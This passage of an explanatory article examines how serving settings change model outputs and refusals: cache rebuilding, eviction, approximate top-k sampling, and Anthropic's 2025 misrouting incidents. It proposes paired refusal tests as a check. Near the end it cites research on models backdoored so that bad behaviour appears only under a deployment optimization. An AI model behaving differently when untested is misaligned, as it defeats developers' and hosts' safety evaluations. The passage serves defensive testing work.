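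*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* is more informative. Its evaluation section gives the temperature, the context window (up to a million tokens) and the software that ran the agent tasks. It doesn't specify which cache format the tests used, although DeepSeek trained the model for a 4-bit cache. The paper's description of the speculative decoder doesn't give an acceptance rule. The evaluation section lists three cybersecurity benchmarks but no refusal benchmark. The cybersecurity benchmarks give the model credit for completing the task, so a refusal would only lower its score.

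The same model uses an approximation for only some requests. Its cache has a global part, which covers the whole conversation, and a local part, which covers the last 128 tokens in each layer. DeepSeek keeps the global part for at least 72 hours but the local part for only minutes. If a user comes back after the local part is gone, the engine has to rebuild it.

An exact rebuild takes a lot of computation because each layer attends to the last 128 tokens of the output of the layer below, so the amount of text it depends on grows with every layer. For the 20 layers in the first half of the model, the engine would have to reprocess 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens. DeepSeek reprocesses only the last 128, so the rebuilt entries are approximate, and everything the model computes afterwards depends on them. The next-token distribution may therefore differ slightly between a follow-up question asked after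 two minutes and the same question asked after two hours.

DeepSeek calls the effect on quality negligible but gives no figure where it describes the method. It uses a similar shortcut in the second half of the model and simulated that one during training. It concedes that selection errors and approximate rebuilding "may still cause capability degradation in untested boundary cases", and plans to test both further. A benchmark that uses a fresh session for each question might never trigger the rebuild.

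### Settings added after training

Once the weights are public, the developer has little control over how people serve them. Qwen can warn operators about using YaRN with short prompts, but it can't stop a host from leaving YaRN on. vLLM and Nvidia tested the accuracy of the options they offer, but only on models they chose. A host that uses another model, or combines two options, may be the first to run that configuration.

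If cache eviction has reached users, it has mostly been through software that hosts add themselves. In *KVzap*, Jégou and Jeblick (2026) counted more than 20 eviction methods in one Nvidia library, but found in January 2026 that none had been added to vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM. The evidence that eviction can delete safety instructions therefore concerns a technique that few users of standard engines would have encountered by then.

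Their own method is meant to change that by training a small network to predict how important each cached entry is and deleting those below a threshold. On three models, it shrank the cache by a factor of about 3 on average, and scores on long-text benchmarks fell by at most 0.6 points. But the share it deletes varies by up to 20% from prompt to prompt, so an operator can test the threshold on a set of prompts and still not know how much of the cache it will delete for the next user's prompt.

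### Anthropic's misrouted requests

Serving faults can occur even when the developer is also the host. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's serving systems that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. The company says that all three were bugs and that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

On August 5, Anthropic's routing system began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming context window of one million tokens. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to those servers. The share of requests sent there peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31.

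About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server during this period. The routing was "sticky", so if a user's first message was misrouted, the follow-ups were likely to go to the same place. Some users therefore got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Customers who reached Claude through other companies were affected less. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix on all platforms by September 18.

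Anthropic doesn't explain why short requests did worse on the long-context servers. Fixed position scaling is one possible cause, since it changes the output even for short prompts, but the servers may also have differed in their software, number formats, or way of dividing the model between chips. The incident therefore doesn't prove that position scaling harms short prompts.

### The approximate top-k fault

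The other two faults began in late August. One was a misconfiguration on Google's TPU chips, where a speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2 and added a test for unexpected characters.

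The last fault was in an approximation that Anthropic used deliberately. Claude picks tokens by top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999, and drops the rest. Each model runs on dozens of chips, so sorting the candidate tokens requires moving data between chips. To save time, Anthropic used approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly but may make mistakes among the least probable ones. When it works correctly, it should barely change the output.

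It had been hiding a bug for months:

1. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU code sometimes lost the most probable token at temperature zero, and added a workaround.
2. Engineers later traced this to number formats. The model computed probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits, so two steps could disagree about which token was on top.
3. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.
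4. The workaround had also been masking a separate bug in approximate top-k, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Losing the top token is among the worst mistakes a sampler can make, because the total variation distance equals the probability of the lost token. In the earlier borderline example, losing "Sorry" would raise "Could" to 0.6 and "Sure" to 0.4, and the model would never open with a refusal. The damage is greatest where the model was most certain. If "Sorry" had a probability of 0.99 and "Sure" had the rest, the reply would always begin with "Sure". Anthropic doesn't say whether the fault changed any refusals.

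Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 traffic. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on a debugging tool could change the result. While investigating, engineers found that exact top-k was no longer as slow as it had been. Anthropic switched back to it, moved more operations to 32-bit precision and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

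### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Before it releases a change, Anthropic runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try the model, and the change goes to a small group of users first. These checks did not catch the faults in time. Anthropic opened its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), in early September, about a month after the misrouting began.

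Anthropic gives several reasons why the faults were hard to detect. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so an answer affected by a fault can still be correct. The benchmark results were noisy. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

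Misrouting was probably also harder to detect because it affected only a fraction of requests. If it lowered accuracy by 10 points on those requests, average accuracy across all Sonnet 4 requests would have dropped by 0.08 points at the start of August and 1.6 points in the worst hour. Ordinary run-to-run noise could hide either drop. A test on a correctly configured server would show no drop, however many questions it included.

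Anthropic responded with evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. Running them continuously on those systems seems the more important change for catching misrouting. A much simpler test might have been enough to catch the top-k bug. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time. A unit test could feed the same probabilities to the exact and approximate versions and check that both return the same top token. It would have to cover the batch sizes used in production, because the bug appeared only at some batch sizes.

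In spring 2026, users complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes in Claude Code and related products, and says that the inference layer was unaffected this time. One familiar reason for the delay in finding the problem, InfoQ (2026) explains, was that Anthropic's staff had been using different builds from the public, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

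### What a small paired test can establish

Refusals are cheaper to check than accuracy, because a paired test sends the same prompts to both configurations and looks only at the ones that change. Suppose the reference configuration refuses 300 harmful prompts and the served configuration refuses all of them too. If the true refusal flip rate were f, the chance of seeing no flips would be (1 − f)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives:

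f = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The flip rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. When no flips occur in a test, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts.

| Refused prompts | Flips | Upper limit on the flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

If each reply is 500 tokens long, running the reference configuration twice and the served configuration once produces 450,000 tokens in total. The context window for a single coding task in DeepSeek's evaluation was more than twice that size. Reasoning models write longer replies, but the test would still be small if replies were ten times as long.

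The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. Testing 300 rewordings of one request provides little evidence about other requests, and the same is true of borderline requests if the test used only blatant ones. A limit of 1% may also be too high. A service that receives 100,000 requests a day that it should refuse could answer nearly 1,000 of them and still be under the limit.

If some prompts flip, the tester needs the second reference run, because with random sampling a prompt that the model refuses 90% of the time will appear to flip in 10% of cases even if the two configurations are identical. The tester should also count prompts that go from answered to refused. With its 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 50 refusals and gained 44. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 60% of the time, so these counts are no evidence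 of a net shift towards compliance.

### Should every configuration be retested?

Repeating a full safety evaluation for every configuration would be impractical. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* lists tests of safeguards, agent safety, alignment, model welfare and reward hacking, as well as tests required by the company's scaling policy. A host that chooses among three cache formats, two attention methods, two position settings, two acceptance rules and three kinds of chip has 72 possible configurations.

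There is also decent evidence that mild settings do little harm. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, 8-bit caches preserved nearly all AdvBench refusals, and the collapses at fewer bits were severe enough to show up in any accuracy test. On this view, a host that sees no drop in accuracy can reasonably assume that refusals are fine too.

*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports results that both sides could cite. It cuts the work of selecting tokens in DeepSeek-V3.2, whose attention is already sparse. The fraction in the table is apparently the share of layers that still select their own tokens. The figures are changes in score, and an asterisk marks those whose error interval excludes zero.

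| Share | LongBench | RULER | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −0.2 | −2.7* | +0.8 |
| 1/4 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| 1/8 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 1/16 | −0.7 | −1.4 | −5.6* |
| 1/32 | −2.7* | −8.6* | −29.8* |
| 1/32, with extra training | −1.1 | −6.4* | −5.2* |

Scores change little down to an eighth, except for a marked drop at a half, which is probably chance because the harsher settings below it did better. At a sixteenth, a host that tested only on LongBench would see a harmless change of 0.7 points and miss a loss of 5.6 on the harder LongBench v2. Even at an eighth, the interval for LongBench v2 runs from −3.6 to +2.8, so a loss of three points is still possible.

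Exempting mild settings requires someone to find out which settings are mild. An FP8 cache has little effect on most models but badly degrades Qwen2.5-7B, and on Hopper GPUs it was unsafe for very long prompts until vLLM fixed the accumulation fault. A malicious developer could also exploit differences between the tested and served configurations. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built models whose bad behaviour appears only after a deployment optimization is switched on.

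Cost may justify not repeating a full system card's evaluations, but it doesn't justify skipping a test of 300 prompts. A sensible minimum for a host would be one hard accuracy test, at the longest context it sells, and one paired refusal test for each configuration that can reach a user, including servers meant only for long requests. If refusal decisions differ from the reference more often than two reference runs differ from each other, the host has a reason to test further. Developers could make this easier by stating the cache format, attention method, position scaling and acceptance rule next to their safety results, so that a host could at least check whether it was serving the configuration the developer tested.
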